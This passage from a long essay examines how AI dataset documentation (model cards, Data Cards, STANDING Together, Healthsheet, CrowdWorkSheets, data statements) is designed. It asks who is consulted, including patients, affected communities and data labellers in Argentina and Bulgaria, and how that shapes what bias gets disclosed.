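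Widder's examples are mostly about how researchers behave. A speaker presenting a large-scale data analysis could explain that the analysis gives an incomplete view and recommend other kinds of work on the same problem. Writers could cite marginalised scholars, as well as people outside universities and technology companies. Conference organisers could treat people with lived experience as experts on the problems they face, and avoid confining them to a separate track. Widder also praises a toolkit by Peaks Krafft and others, which includes a flowchart and a questionnaire for communities that want to audit surveillance technology themselves.

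He doesn't write a sample entry for a model card. For a toxicity classifier such as Perspective, an invented one might read:

> Our figures come from artificial sentences containing identity terms. We did not test African American English. A test could measure how often the program wrongly flags the dialect, but not how repeated flags affect a person's willingness to join a discussion. Before you use the program, we recommend consulting commenters on your site who speak the dialect. Two speakers describe their experience in the attached statement. They wrote it themselves, and we paid them for their time.

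A model card today could include the admission that nobody tested the dialect, which is an ordinary limitation. Widder's proposal would add the rest, which names something a test would miss and gives the reader a way to find out about it.

An entry like this would take a developer little effort, but Widder offers no evidence that readers would act on it. It could also become a stock phrase. "Numbers cannot capture lived experience" is true of every model, so it would be no more useful to a buyer than the vague bias warnings already common on Hugging Face. For now, Widder asks only for an acknowledgement of the limits of measurement, because he expects that anything more would seem nonsensical to people until such practices become routine.

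The developer would also still choose which speakers to ask and whether to attach what they wrote. A company that told an employee that nobody had asked for different hands would probably not publish her account of them. Widder sees this weakness in many projects that invite the public to help design AI. He writes that these projects fall short when the people invited have no say in the terms of their participation, including what counts as knowledge.

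## Who is consulted when a documentation template is designed

The people who design a documentation template decide which questions developers will still be answering years later. If they think of gender but not dialect, most cards based on their template will probably cover gender and omit dialect. Widder finds that affected people lack a say in many participatory projects. Template designers could give them one early on, but seldom have.

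### What 51 published tools show

Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, reviewed the published tools for documenting datasets. In February 2025 they searched Google and seven academic databases and conference collections, and followed up references. They found 1,582 records, rejected 1,408 on the title and abstract, assessed the other 174 in full and kept 59. Eight of the 59 are studies of existing tools, including Boyd's experiment with engineers. The other 51 propose tools, which include lists of questions like the datasheet, looser frameworks and software.

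The designers of 30 of the 51 tools never mention involving stakeholders. The designers of the other 21 do, but stakeholders took part in only ten of those cases, and designers reported using what they heard in the tool in only two. Some designers may have used advice without saying so, but even a generous allowance for this would leave most of the tools without outside input.

These figures do not measure how often affected communities were consulted. The researchers' examples of stakeholders are users and policymakers, and the user of a documentation tool is normally someone who makes or chooses datasets. A designer who interviewed a few engineers could count as having involved stakeholders, so the number of tools that affected people helped to design may be well below ten. The researchers also recorded each tool's intended audience. Dataset creators were an audience for 46 of the 51 tools,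 and none of the nine audience categories is for the people the data describes.

The remedy that Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues propose also focuses mainly on practitioners. They want researchers to pause designing new tools and work with industry to find out what kind of documentation would work there. This could well lead to more datasheets, but it would not by itself bring patients or speakers of African American English into the discussion.

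Some designers of documentation tools want a dataset's creators to reflect, some want its users to scrutinise it, and others want to repair disorganised stores of data. The first proposal for a tool rarely came with evidence that the tool achieved its purpose. By the review's count, only 12 of the 51 proposals included an evaluation. The researchers mention Data Cards and Boyd's small experiment as exceptions.

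The designers also said little about the work they were creating for others. An engineer filling in a datasheet has to find out what the crowd workers earned, which may be in another department's records. If the workers were co-authors, they could supply the figure themselves. Other tools require the engineer to judge whether the data might offend people whose culture the engineer doesn't know. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues call this ethical interpretive labour. They criticise designers for leaving it to individuals when employers should provide time, records and expert help. Automation may only shift the work to someone else, such as whoever has to check what a language model wrote.

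This labour is a source of complaints about templates, and it is also a reason to consult affected communities. An engineer who has to guess how a community would react will often guess badly, and someone from that community might answer the question in a few minutes.

The researchers searched only for material in English, and they acknowledge that the vast majority of what they found represents a Western approach to documentation. They also had no access to tools that companies keep private. Their counts may therefore leave out consultative traditions elsewhere.

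### Data Cards, developed inside a company

Pushkarna and colleagues developed Data Cards over 24 months by writing 22 of them with 12 teams at Google. They ran three days of activities with 30 employees who made, used or reviewed datasets, and surveyed 191 employees about which of 31 topics mattered most. The only outsiders in the main studies were nine people in a focus group, who worked in fields such as law, policy, product design and academic research.

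Working closely with the teams exposed problems that a designer outside the company could easily have missed. Teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, which carried over the old card's errors. They also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, so readers could not tell an irrelevant question from an unanswered one.

The researchers devised a framework called OFTEn to help teams think of questions that the template lacks. The name stands for origins, factuals, transformations, experience and "n=1", meaning a single example from the dataset. A team chooses a topic, such as consent, and draws a grid with these five stages down the side and the words who, what, when, where, why and how across the top. The team then uses each cell to think of a question. The questions below are invented.

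| Stage | What it covers | A question about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Planning, purposes and sources | Who decided whether to seek consent? |
| Factuals | Counts and other facts that software can compute | How many people consented, and how many refused? |
| Transformations | Cleaning, filtering and labelling | What happened to the records of people who withdrew? |
| Experience | Use in research, tests and products | Does this use go beyond what people agreed to? |
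| N=1 | Individual examples | What did one person in the dataset read before agreeing? |

The grid is a sensible way to find gaps, because a team that thinks of consent only as a form to sign at the start has to consider what happens later. Under "experience", teams can also record feedback from a product's users and from people who contributed data. But the quality of the questions depends on who is present when the team fills in the grid.

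In one of the case studies, a team at Google was using Wikipedia biographies to build a test set for translation software, because earlier datasets had too few names from outside the United States. Writing the card took about 20 hours and made the team rethink parts of the design. Expert colleagues pointed out that a person's gender is hard to establish from a biography. The team decided to record "perceived gender", based on gendered words in the text, and used the labels masculine, feminine and, for biographies of groups, neutral.

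The team also justified in the card why the dataset has no non-binary individuals. This is honest, and it tells developers not to rely on the dataset for testing how software translates text about non-binary people. However, Pushkarna and colleagues describe discussions with experts and do not mention any with non-binary people, who might have preferred an imperfect category to none. The card does not record what they thought of the team's reasons.

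The researchers also published the Data Cards Playbook, a set of workshop activities with templates that any organisation can download. Participants identify the stakeholders, describe the card's audience, track the team's progress and evaluate the result. The researchers tried the workshops in several fields, including health data and research with communities.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, examine the playbook as one of three case studies of participation in AI. Most of them worked at Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, so the criticism came mostly from insiders. They credit the playbook with encouraging critical reflection, which can build trust between the people involved. But they object that participants receive predefined roles and clear tasks, all of which serve the quality of the dataset, and have little or no room to question the larger purpose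 of the system.

Critics give the example of a computer vision system that an authority uses to target refugees. Better data and a better card may make the system more accurate, but that does not help the refugees. A supporter of Data Cards could fairly reply that a card has a place for unacceptable uses and is not meant to decide which systems should exist. This also confirms the criticism, because a refugee in a workshop on the card could improve the description of the system but not argue against building it.

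Pushkarna and colleagues conclude that "diverse, non-traditional stakeholders" should take part earlier. "Non-traditional" seems to refer, at least in part, to non-engineers in product and policy jobs. A company could therefore follow this advice fully without consulting anyone outside the company.

### STANDING Together, developed with patients and the public

The STANDING Together recommendations cover datasets for AI in health care. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes their development. The project began in December 2021 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer a series of questionnaires and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds.

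| Stage | Date | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review and survey | From December 2021 | Researchers, a working group and a patient and public committee | 30 draft items |
| First online vote | September–October 2022 | 194 | Comments and revisions |
| Second online vote | November–December 2022 | 106 | No items removed |
| Public consultation | After the second vote | Anyone who responded online | One new item |
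| Third online vote | April–May 2023 | 71 | A vote on the new item |
| Two-day meeting in Birmingham, England | June 2023 | 26 | Three items removed, one added and 29 agreed |

On average, members of the public made up 15.6% of the online voters, compared with 30.5% for computer and data scientists. If the first round was typical, about 30 members of the public voted in it.

The voting rules gave the Birmingham meeting most of the power to reject items. In the online rounds, an item was dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item met that threshold. At the meeting, an item needed 70% of the votes to stay. The larger online group could get an item reworded, but the 26 people at the meeting decided which items to keep. Three of those 26 represented the patient and public committee.

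The project's reach is also easy to overstate. Alderman and colleagues' figure of 58 countries includes people who accessed a draft on the project's website. The voters in the Delphi study came from 25 countries, and the working group and meeting together represented nine. *Data Fit for Health Equity* (2025) nevertheless states that over 350 people from 58 countries took part in the voting.

Even so, patients and the public had a much larger role than in the development of Data Cards. Two patients were co-investigators. The 12-member committee met every quarter, used its members' experience of health inequality to guide the scope and wording, and approved the first list of items along with the working group. That list drew partly on a review of academic papers, *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* (2023), which did not cover government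 reports or other non-academic material. Public members could therefore challenge the researchers' starting point, but they did not write it from scratch.

In *Exploring patient and public participation in the STANDING Together initiative* (Gath, Leung and colleagues, 2024), several public members describe their work on the initiative. They helped to apply for funding, design the study and write the publications. "We weren't here just for decoration!" one member said. Another said that restricting public members to a limited set of activities "doesn't work". Birhane and colleagues make a similar complaint about the playbook's fixed roles.

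The article is a useful first-hand account, but its authors include members of the research team, and everyone involved had reason to present the project as a success. They say that public members improved the recommendations but give no example of one that a public member added or rewrote. Alderman and colleagues published a record of how each item changed, with votes by type of participant, so outsiders can at least check where the groups disagreed.

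### What the recommendations say about under-represented groups

Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for people who create health datasets. They should summarise which groups a dataset contains, explain how they chose the categories, and point out any groups known to be missing. For example, people with impaired mobility may not be able to attend the screening appointment for a clinical trial, so the trial's data will contain too few of them.

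Dataset creators should report how much information is missing for each group and how the collection process may have excluded people. A questionnaire in one language excludes people who can't read that language. A hospital's records may have more gaps for patients who can't afford to travel there. Some bias comes from the equipment. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure oxygen in the blood, give readings that are too high for people with darker skin.

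The other 11 recommendations are for people who use the data to build or test a health product. Before testing, they should identify groups at risk of worse results or harm, and report the product's performance for each. They should also look for unexpected gaps in other groups. A developer who followed these steps with a skin cancer detector would have to test it by skin colour or explain why this was impossible.

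The recommendations do not include a fixed list of groups. The project was originally funded to work on bias relating to race and ethnicity, but the participants came to see that the relevant characteristics, which may include caste or tribe, differ between countries. This flexibility makes the recommendations usable in more countries, but it also lets a creator choose the groups, which is how dialect was left out of Perspective's card.

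Detailed records can endanger the people they describe. In some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. Alderman and colleagues recommend reporting only group totals when individual records would put people in danger. Members of the group are likely to know such dangers better than a data scientist in another country, which is a strong practical reason to consult them.

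The recommendations also extend the idea of harm beyond wrong predictions to include what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. In a hospital, for example, a doctor could believe an algorithm's output over a patient's own account of her symptoms.

However, the recommendations don't oblige anyone to repeat the consultation that produced them, so a company could consult no patients, explain this openly and still follow them. Creators should describe the role of any patient and public groups, and report any efforts to share findings with the people in the data or say why they shared nothing. People with "relevant lived experience" are one of several suggested sources of advice on which groups to test.

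### What the earlier Healthsheet already covered

*Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022), an older template that adapts the datasheet for health data, drew on a narrower consultation. All ten researchers worked at Google. They interviewed 21 experts from medicine, engineering, research, law, policy, privacy and bioethics, and tried the template on three existing datasets. They call the study participatory, but they sought professionals rather than patients.

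The professionals identified many of the same problems. One asked how a dataset's makers had defined a heart attack, because the choice between a blood test and symptoms can exclude women and people from ethnic minorities. Two of the test datasets were about multiple sclerosis, which can cause tremor and poor eyesight. The researchers saw that collecting data through a phone app could exclude people with these symptoms, so they added questions about accessibility.

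The interviewees disagreed most about whether creators should report their own demographics. Most wanted to keep the question. Four thought other matters should come first, such as who was eligible for a study and how labellers made their decisions, and two of them wanted to remove or change the question. One argued that a cystic fibrosis dataset would be the same whoever had made it. Another warned that ten white men of similar ages might sincerely describe their team as diverse.

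Rostamzadeh and colleagues kept the demographics question and added one about expertise. None of the 18 STANDING Together recommendations for dataset creators includes the demographics question, although creators should say who they are and, where possible, reflect on their own assumptions. In this respect, Rostamzadeh and colleagues' template, which professionals designed, requires more of its writers than the STANDING Together recommendations, which were designed with the public.

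Alderman and colleagues say that many of the items in STANDING Together came from Healthsheet and the original datasheet, and Negar Rostamzadeh worked on both Healthsheet and STANDING Together. Patients therefore should not be credited with everything in STANDING Together about under-represented groups. They more plausibly influenced its attention to plain language and respectful wording, which was part of the committee's job, but nobody has separated their influence from that of the other participants.

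### The case against consulting more widely

Consultation is expensive. STANDING Together needed two years of meetings, explanatory videos, travel and payments, which a small research team could not afford. But Data Cards also took two years, with hardly any outside participants. Designers have to develop a template only once, so the cost is modest when spread over all the datasets that creators might document with it.

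The work of filling in the template is a more serious problem, because it recurs with every dataset. People who are consulted usually want the template to cover their concerns, and few of them will have to complete it. Alderman and colleagues recommend using their 29 items alongside both Healthsheet and the original datasheet. An engineer with a deadline may complete none of the three. One of the experts interviewed for Healthsheet thought people would need "either a carrot or stick", and another could imagine a creator wanting to hide a dataset's oddities.

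STANDING Together partly answers this by letting creators state that they could not meet a recommendation, and why. Admitting a gap takes little time and, as one of Boyd's engineers showed, can still make a reader think. But this works only if creators admit gaps instead of skipping the question.

Consultation also places demands on participants. The online voters in the STANDING Together study received no reward, and their number fell from 194 to 106 between the first two rounds. Committee members who attended the final meeting were paid for their time. The members quoted by Gath and colleagues were pleased with how the team treated them, but one saw a risk that the public would have to find and fill the gaps in their own technical knowledge, which this member considered the researchers' job. The team offered training and a named contact, and Gath and colleagues advise other projects to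 budget for such support from the start.

Consultation work can also fall on the same few people. In an article published by Understanding Patient Data, a British organisation concerned with the use of health records, two patients and an AI ethics specialist say they have reviewed more AI projects than they can count. Their experience makes them harder for a developer to mislead, but it also means that two people's views may shape dozens of systems while other patients are never asked. Projects could pay experienced reviewers to work alongside newcomers, as the STANDING Together committee did to some extent. Its members ranged from people new to public involvement to a co-author of the UK's national standards for it.

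A company may also consult people just to say that it did. Birhane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" and quote a 1969 essay by Sherry Arnstein, who wrote that participation without redistributing power lets the powerful claim they considered every side. The patients writing for Understanding Patient Data similarly distinguish talking at a patient from talking with one. The review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues gives some grounds for suspicion, since the designers of eight of the ten tools that involved stakeholders did not report incorporating what they heard.

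This is an argument for continuing to seek advice and showing what it changed. STANDING Together's record of changes is a good model. A company could still publish a flattering record, so participants also need to be free to publish their own account, including any advice the company rejected.

Deciding who may speak for a group is harder. Birhane and colleagues point to British colonial rule in the 1920s, when administrators governed through local chiefs and claimed that this made their rule legitimate. A company that chooses one agreeable representative of a community does something similar on a small scale. Open invitations tend to miss people with little free time, poor literacy or no useful contacts. STANDING Together worked mostly online and in English, which Alderman and colleagues acknowledge will have excluded some people.

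Gath and colleagues argue that there is no single patient voice, and that researchers should keep asking who is missing. A template's designers can invite several people from a group, record where they disagree and avoid presenting the result as the group's opinion. Some communities set the terms themselves so that outsiders don't choose their representatives. People can also refuse to take part, which Birhane and colleagues regard as a form of participation.

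The claim that wider consultation produces more revealing documents is reasonable but untested. Birhane and colleagues argue that the benefits of participation are often gradual and intangible, such as new skills or a sense of empowerment, and that a cost-benefit analysis is too blunt to measure them. That may be true of empowerment, but it does not excuse researchers from measuring whether a template exposes bias. They could give some dataset creators the Healthsheet and others the STANDING Together recommendations, then count how many missing groups each set of creators disclosed.

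Even a successful consultation has limited authority. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by a private company cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses force to apply the law. Residents of a city could help design the datasheet for a police face recognition system, and might make it far more informative about who is likely to be misidentified. Their help would not mean that the city had consented to the system, and the police should not present it as consent.

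## Data workers in Argentina and Bulgaria: documentation written from the labeller's side

Data workers, who are paid to collect, label or check training data, usually have no more say in a dataset's documentation than the people described in the data. They have often looked at more of the examples than anyone else, and they know which ones were hard to label and what the client told them to write.

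In 2019 the sociologist Milagros Miceli began fieldwork at two outsourcing companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Both practise impact sourcing, the industry's term for hiring people from poor or marginalised groups and selling their work at low prices. The Argentine company, which the researchers call Emérita in one paper and Alamo in later ones, had about 200 data workers in Buenos Aires, mostly young people from slums and very poor districts. It paid them the legal minimum wage, which left them below the poverty line. The Bulgarian company, Action Data (also a pseudonym), had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East and were paid by the picture or label.

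### Clients who choose the categories

For *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) observed the two companies for several weeks and conducted 30 interviews. Sixteen were long interviews with the companies' workers and managers. Most of the other 14 were with managers at larger labelling companies and engineers who work on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.

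One client, a western European maker of identification systems, ordered photographs of faces from five "ethnicities": Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. Action Data's founder, whom the researchers call Eva, thought it "very debatable" whether these five could classify people around the world, but nobody negotiated the list. In orders like this one, the client writes the instructions and project managers brief the workers, who then start collecting.

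Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, describe a similar job for a local company that was developing face recognition for mobile phones. The company wanted labels for pictures that looked like people's private photo albums. It emailed the workers instructions to mark each face with a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. About 98% of Action Data's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no label for people from there.

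### Four obstacles, and the proposal of reflexivity

Documentation could record who drew up such a list and why, but Miceli and colleagues found four obstacles in their 2021 study. One is unequal power, since the client decides what to document and may treat product details as secret. Another is that people keep records for different purposes. Eva wanted proof of what a client had ordered, in case the client added demands later. Alamo also used its records to monitor workers, and noted who had made a mistake even if the team had fixed it before the client noticed.

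Documentation can also make a job unprofitable, according to an analyst at Alamo, who gave the example of a client buying 80 hours of work and the team spending 20 of them documenting. Finished documents can be hard to use. Alamo's staff had written the same objectives in three places, and many of Action Data's workers struggled to read instructions in English.

The researchers propose reflexivity, an idea they take from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. The people who make a dataset would jointly examine and record the assumptions and working relationships behind it. They would consider whether a refugee on piece rates can question an engineer's order, and whether a face shows a person's race. They would also stop treating labels as facts that somebody merely collected.

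The 2020 paper offers four practical questions. Whose product do the labels serve? Whose reasoning is behind the categories? Who settled disagreements? Who decided that a label was correct? For the phone albums, the answer to the first three is the client. Eva decided whether labels were correct when she did the final checks, and she said that the company usually followed the client's interpretation.

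### From an instruction to an error that no datasheet shows

The phone albums also show how an instruction could lead to bias. Suppose a labeller has to classify a photograph of a Syrian man. None of the seven ethnicities fits, so the labeller picks "Caucasian". The developers train a model on labels like this one, and it learns to classify similar faces as Caucasian. They then test it on photographs that other workers labelled under the same instructions, so when it classifies another Syrian man as Caucasian, they count the answer as correct.

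Testing each group separately doesn't help, because the groups come from the same list of labels. In an invented example, 5,400 faces carry the label "Caucasian", and 400 of them are Middle Eastern. A phone fails to recognise 25% of those 400 people and 4% of the other 5,000. That makes 300 failures in 5,400, or 5.6%. The developers see a slightly high error rate for Caucasian faces and have no reason to suspect that the phone fails about six times as often for one group within that label as for the rest.

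In an ordinary datasheet, the creator would report 5,400 Caucasian faces, which is an accurate count of the labels. A careful creator might add that the categories came from a client's email, but the standard questions don't require anyone to justify them. Miceli and colleagues object to the datasheet's question about subpopulations for this reason. They also argue that naming the data collectors and stating their pay does not show who could overrule whom.

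### The workshops

Miceli, Yang and colleagues next set out to redesign documentation with the workers, in a study published as *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022). The study took two and a half years and included 33 interviews and five online workshops. Both companies had already changed their records after earlier feedback from the researchers, but managers had led the changes. Alamo had built an internal wiki with a page for each project. Action Data had drafted forms for a scope of work, a description of the dataset, and a "post-mortem" report at the end of a project.

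Action Data had also moved most of its labelling abroad. By November 2021, workers in Syria were doing 90% of its projects through a partner organisation that the researchers call Ranua.

| Workshop | Length | Who attended |
|---|---|---|
| Alamo, two sessions, October 2021 | Two hours each | 13 data workers and four managers |
| Action Data, first day, November 2021 | 90 minutes | 13 data workers in Syria, and managers |
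| Action Data, second day | Three hours | Workers, managers and three researchers from a client, a Nordic university |
| Action Data, third day | Two hours | The Syrian data workers only |

Alamo's management refused the researchers' repeated requests to invite a client. It also turned down a workers-only session, citing scheduling. Because the company also had a say in which workers could attend, the Alamo workshops show what selected employees were willing to say in front of their managers.

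Alamo's managers valued the wiki as a training aid, because a worker could look up which software a project used and decide to learn it. But clients wanted confidentiality, so the managers kept the pages vague or restricted access to them. The workers asked for complete versions, and some had not known they could read about other projects. Alamo's largest customer kept adding requirements, another client passed the documents around its own offices, and one team leader had begun to wonder who the documentation was for.

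Clients and workers differed most clearly in a role-play on Action Data's second day. The Nordic researchers were developing an alarm for people who fall into a harbour, and the Syrian workers had labelled thermal camera footage for it. The researchers played the labellers and wrote down what they would need to know, such as the categories, how to treat unusual cases and how precise to be. The real labellers then added two questions the researchers had missed: how much they would earn, and what harm the work might do, both to the people in the footage and to workers who have to look at violent material.

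The workers also explained that precision depends partly on pay, because more exact labelling is harder and can lower what they earn. On the third day, when no managers or clients were present, they talked mostly about money. The managers divided each client's payment equally among the team, however much each person had done, and the workers had no say in how many people shared it.

### Ten questions, and no clear place for an objection

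After the workshops, Miceli and colleagues drew up five principles rather than a finished template. The principles are that documentation should be a joint effort, let information flow in both directions, continue throughout a project, fit into existing routines and suit different users. Each comes with two questions based on what the workers had said, and the questions cover the client, the team, the source and use of the data, the task, the tools, the history of changes, the difficulty, the pay and the lessons learned.

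Nearly all of these are questions that workers want a client or manager to answer, so the documentation is designed more for labellers than to be written by them. The main exception is the report on lessons learned, which would cover unusual cases and any mismatch between effort and pay. Action Data's workers saw this report as a way to tell clients whether the price had been fair.

It is less clear whether a worker could use the documentation to object to an instruction. Workers at both companies wanted their feedback to reach clients, and the researchers recommend recording conflicting views instead of forcing a consensus. But none of the ten questions asks whether anyone disagreed with a category. According to notes from the Action Data workshops, labellers contributed to documentation only if someone requested it, and Ranua took part only in the post-mortem.

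The client would be the main reader of any objection. The design does not oblige the client to reply, or to keep the objection with the dataset when passing it on. An objection in an end-of-project report would also arrive after the workers had finished labelling. The study did not test the ten questions on a real project, so there is no evidence yet of what workers would write or what clients would do about it.

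### CrowdWorkSheets: documentation about labellers

The same year, *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) set out 25 questions for dataset makers who hire labellers through online platforms. Most of the researchers worked at Google, including two at Jigsaw, which makes Perspective. They reject the common assumption that labellers are interchangeable, because a person's background can affect which label they choose.

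| Subject | What the dataset's maker reports in CrowdWorkSheets | What workers in the 2022 workshops wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | How much labellers earned, and by what standard | What a project pays, and afterwards whether that was fair |
| Instructions | The exact wording, and any checks that it was clear | Categories, unusual cases and grounds for rejecting work, with a log of changes |
| Risks | Risks to labellers, and whether they knew beforehand | A warning about violent or offensive material |
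| Use | Any attempt to track or limit how others use the data | The intended product and, at Action Data, a written promise not to use sensitive data harmfully |
| Disagreement | Patterns among labellers, and how individual answers became final labels | A way to send feedback to the client |
| People affected | Whether communities that a model may affect are among the labellers | Possible harm to the people in the data |

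CrowdWorkSheets is stronger on disagreement between labellers. Dataset makers often collect several labels for each example and keep only the majority's choice. If two labellers call a comment toxic and a third does not, the published label is "toxic" and the third opinion is left out. A maker who answers the CrowdWorkSheets questions has to disclose this practice. The answers can show that labellers disagreed, and perhaps that one group disagreed more than another, but the third labeller has nowhere to explain why they thought the comment was harmless.

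Díaz and colleagues illustrate their questions with an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. The team building it recruits people who have experienced online harassment and pays them well. To keep out members of hateful communities, it picks several tweets it considers unmistakably toxic and rejects any applicant who labels them otherwise. This precaution is reasonable, but it depends on the team's judgement. If the team misread a harmless tweet in African American English as toxic, the test would exclude the people who understood it, and their disagreement would never reach the analysis.

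For *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, a 2025 study of video labelling, the researchers filled in CrowdWorkSheets themselves. They acknowledge that what counts as an "anomalous" event is ambiguous, and explain that they collected three annotations of each type per video to reduce individual bias and choose the most "valid" one. Their answers help anyone who wants to repeat the work, but they describe how the researchers handled the labellers' opinions and leave out what the labellers thought an anomaly was.

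### Did labellers expose a bias?

None of these studies documents a labeller's written objection that led someone to find or correct a bias in a dataset. The researchers argue that this could happen, and their fieldwork gives reasons for both hope and doubt.

The phone albums are a reason for doubt. Ali, who managed the job and worked on it as a labeller, said it was easy. He zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes to show the researcher how he could tell who was over 65, and said, "Everything is clear!" No one on the team had asked him any questions about the categories. The misgivings came from Eva, from an intern and from the researchers.

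This silence is hard to interpret. The interviews were in English, which many of the workers spoke only to a limited extent, and Eva had helped to select the workers. The intern thought that the company lacked the vocabulary to explain race and gender categories to workers with a different mother tongue. Some labellers may have kept objections to themselves. Others may have trusted the client's judgement over their own, as a reviewer in Buenos Aires did on an earlier project. She had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, then decided she had been "wrong all along".

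In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) provide better evidence that labellers notice bias. They examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people, mostly data workers at Alamo and on three online platforms in Venezuela. One task was to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. Many of the Latin American workers said this American way of dividing people made no sense to them.

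A worker called Gonzalo, who had labelled posts for hate speech, said the client would not count a sentence such as "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. He also knew that the client would mark his answer wrong if he followed his own judgement. He recognised a likely bias from his own experience, much as the Black participants in Penn State's experiment noticed a slight to their own group. But he told two researchers, not the client, and nobody tested whether a model trained on those labels missed abuse of Latinos.

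Miceli and Posada found one bias in the same collection just by reading the instructions, without a labeller's help. In a task on racist images, the client had told workers not to count a type of antisemitic meme as racist. Publishing the exact instructions, as CrowdWorkSheets recommends, may therefore let outsiders find some biases without consulting workers and putting their jobs at risk. It would not expose a problem that appears only in the examples.

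Díaz and colleagues review research showing that local knowledge can change how people label data. When people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods labelled images from the Twitter accounts of gang-involved young people, their answers differed significantly from those of trained social work students. But prior knowledge can also cause mistakes. In another study, medical experts were more likely than other people to say that a text stated a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact was true.

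Labellers also learn things from the work itself. The Syrian workers explained that crowded scenes took more concentration and that poor image quality doubled the effort, while their pay stayed the same. Those conditions give workers a reason to hurry through difficult frames. A developer of a harbour alarm would want to know this, since the labels may be least reliable when many people are close together. A labeller could write that warning in one sentence, without having the same background as the people on the quay.

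### Secrecy and the risk of speaking

Confidentiality agreements limit what workers can learn as well as what they can say. For one client, Alamo's workers photographed their own and their relatives' identity cards and altered some of the images to help train a program that detects fakes. Some were uneasy. A manager told Miceli and Posada that managers had to reassure the workers that nobody would use the cards for a crime, but could not reveal much about the client's plans because of a confidentiality agreement. The workers could not find out exactly what the dataset was for, even though they both labelled it and appeared in it.

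The researchers also had to sign such agreements at both companies, so they left out some details about clients and labels. A labeller who wanted to publish an objection would face similar restrictions with far less protection.

Workers also risk losing income. Instructions on the Venezuelan platforms included threats to ban workers and withhold their pay for "low quality" answers, and an answer counted as good if it matched the client's. These workers could not send feedback to clients. At Alamo, workers' concerns went through managers and rarely reached the client. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid.

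Under these conditions, workers would probably leave a heading for disagreements empty. To use it, they would need to know that they could not lose pay for objecting, and some would need anonymity. Anonymity conflicts with one of the workers' own proposals. Workers at both companies favoured a log of changes that names the person who made each entry, which would help settle disputes with a client but would also identify anyone who complained.

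### Workers who run the research

Some newer projects don't go through the employer. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli describes an attempt to let the people usually studied do the research themselves. She recalls meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria, some barely out of childhood, who were labelling satellite images for drones. This makes the request for a written promise about harmful uses easier to understand.

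The union ACMU and the organisation PersonalData.IO produced *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) and agreed on the budget together. They met online every week from August 2024 to March 2025. Members used their own knowledge to gather information about labelling companies, and a data scientist combined it into a map, which the group then corrected. They also prepared a questionnaire for other data workers, wrote the consent form jointly, and sent the questionnaire out through the union's network.

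This is more fully the workers' own documentation than the 2021 workshops were, since no manager could refuse them a meeting. However, it covers the industry rather than a particular dataset. A map of companies can help a buyer or journalist find out who did the labelling, but it won't show that a client's list of ethnicities left out the Middle East.

Even labellers who are independent of their employer do not necessarily represent the people a system affects. The Syrian workers did not live near the Nordic harbour. A Venezuelan worker can explain why American racial categories seem strange in Caracas, but has no special insight into how African Americans want a system to describe them. CrowdWorkSheets does have dataset makers check for this mismatch, but it lets them decide which communities to consider.

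Another approach is to recruit labellers for what they know about the subject. Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, held workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news stories about gender-related violence in several languages. Participants could discuss a story as they labelled it instead of guessing what a client wanted. A company that outsources thousands of images at a few cents each is unlikely to do this for every dataset, but it could for the few categories most likely to cause harm, such as race or hate speech, before sending the rest of the work to people who have no say in the categories.

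## Documentation made with language communities and food cultures

People whose language or customs a dataset records know things that its labellers may not, such as which stories belong to one family, or that an encyclopedia has merged three dishes into one. Two research projects have tried to document this kind of knowledge. One produced a toolkit for planning language datasets, based on rules that Indigenous and deaf communities have written for researchers. The other collected data on dishes from around the world and used it to look for bias in image generators and language models.

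### What a data statement records about speakers

Bender and Friedman's data statement has separate entries for speakers and labellers, each with details such as age, gender, ethnicity and native language. This helps a developer trace a problem. If a program mishandles a dialect, the dataset may contain too few of its speakers, or the labellers may have misunderstood them.

People who write data statements often can't describe the speakers whose language they collected. *DaN+* (2021) introduces a collection of Danish news and social media texts used to train programs that find names. Its data statement gives the age range, ethnicity and occupations of the four labellers, but lists the gender, age, ethnicity and class of the social media users as unknown. In *Did they answer?* (2021), on testimony to the US Congress, the missing information is about the labellers. The researchers hired crowd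 workers and didn't collect their age, gender, race or first language. The entry on labellers fully describes only the researcher who wrote the labelling guidelines.

*VAANI* (2026), on a very large collection of Indian speech, illustrates what such an entry can reveal when a project does ask. Women make up 52.8% of its 158,441 speakers, so gender looks well balanced. But 61% of the speakers are between 20 and 30, and only 0.15%, or about 240 people, are 70 or older. A company building a telephone service for pensioners can see from these figures that it should test the service on older people first, but not which words or sounds will cause trouble.

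### A second version, revised with practitioners

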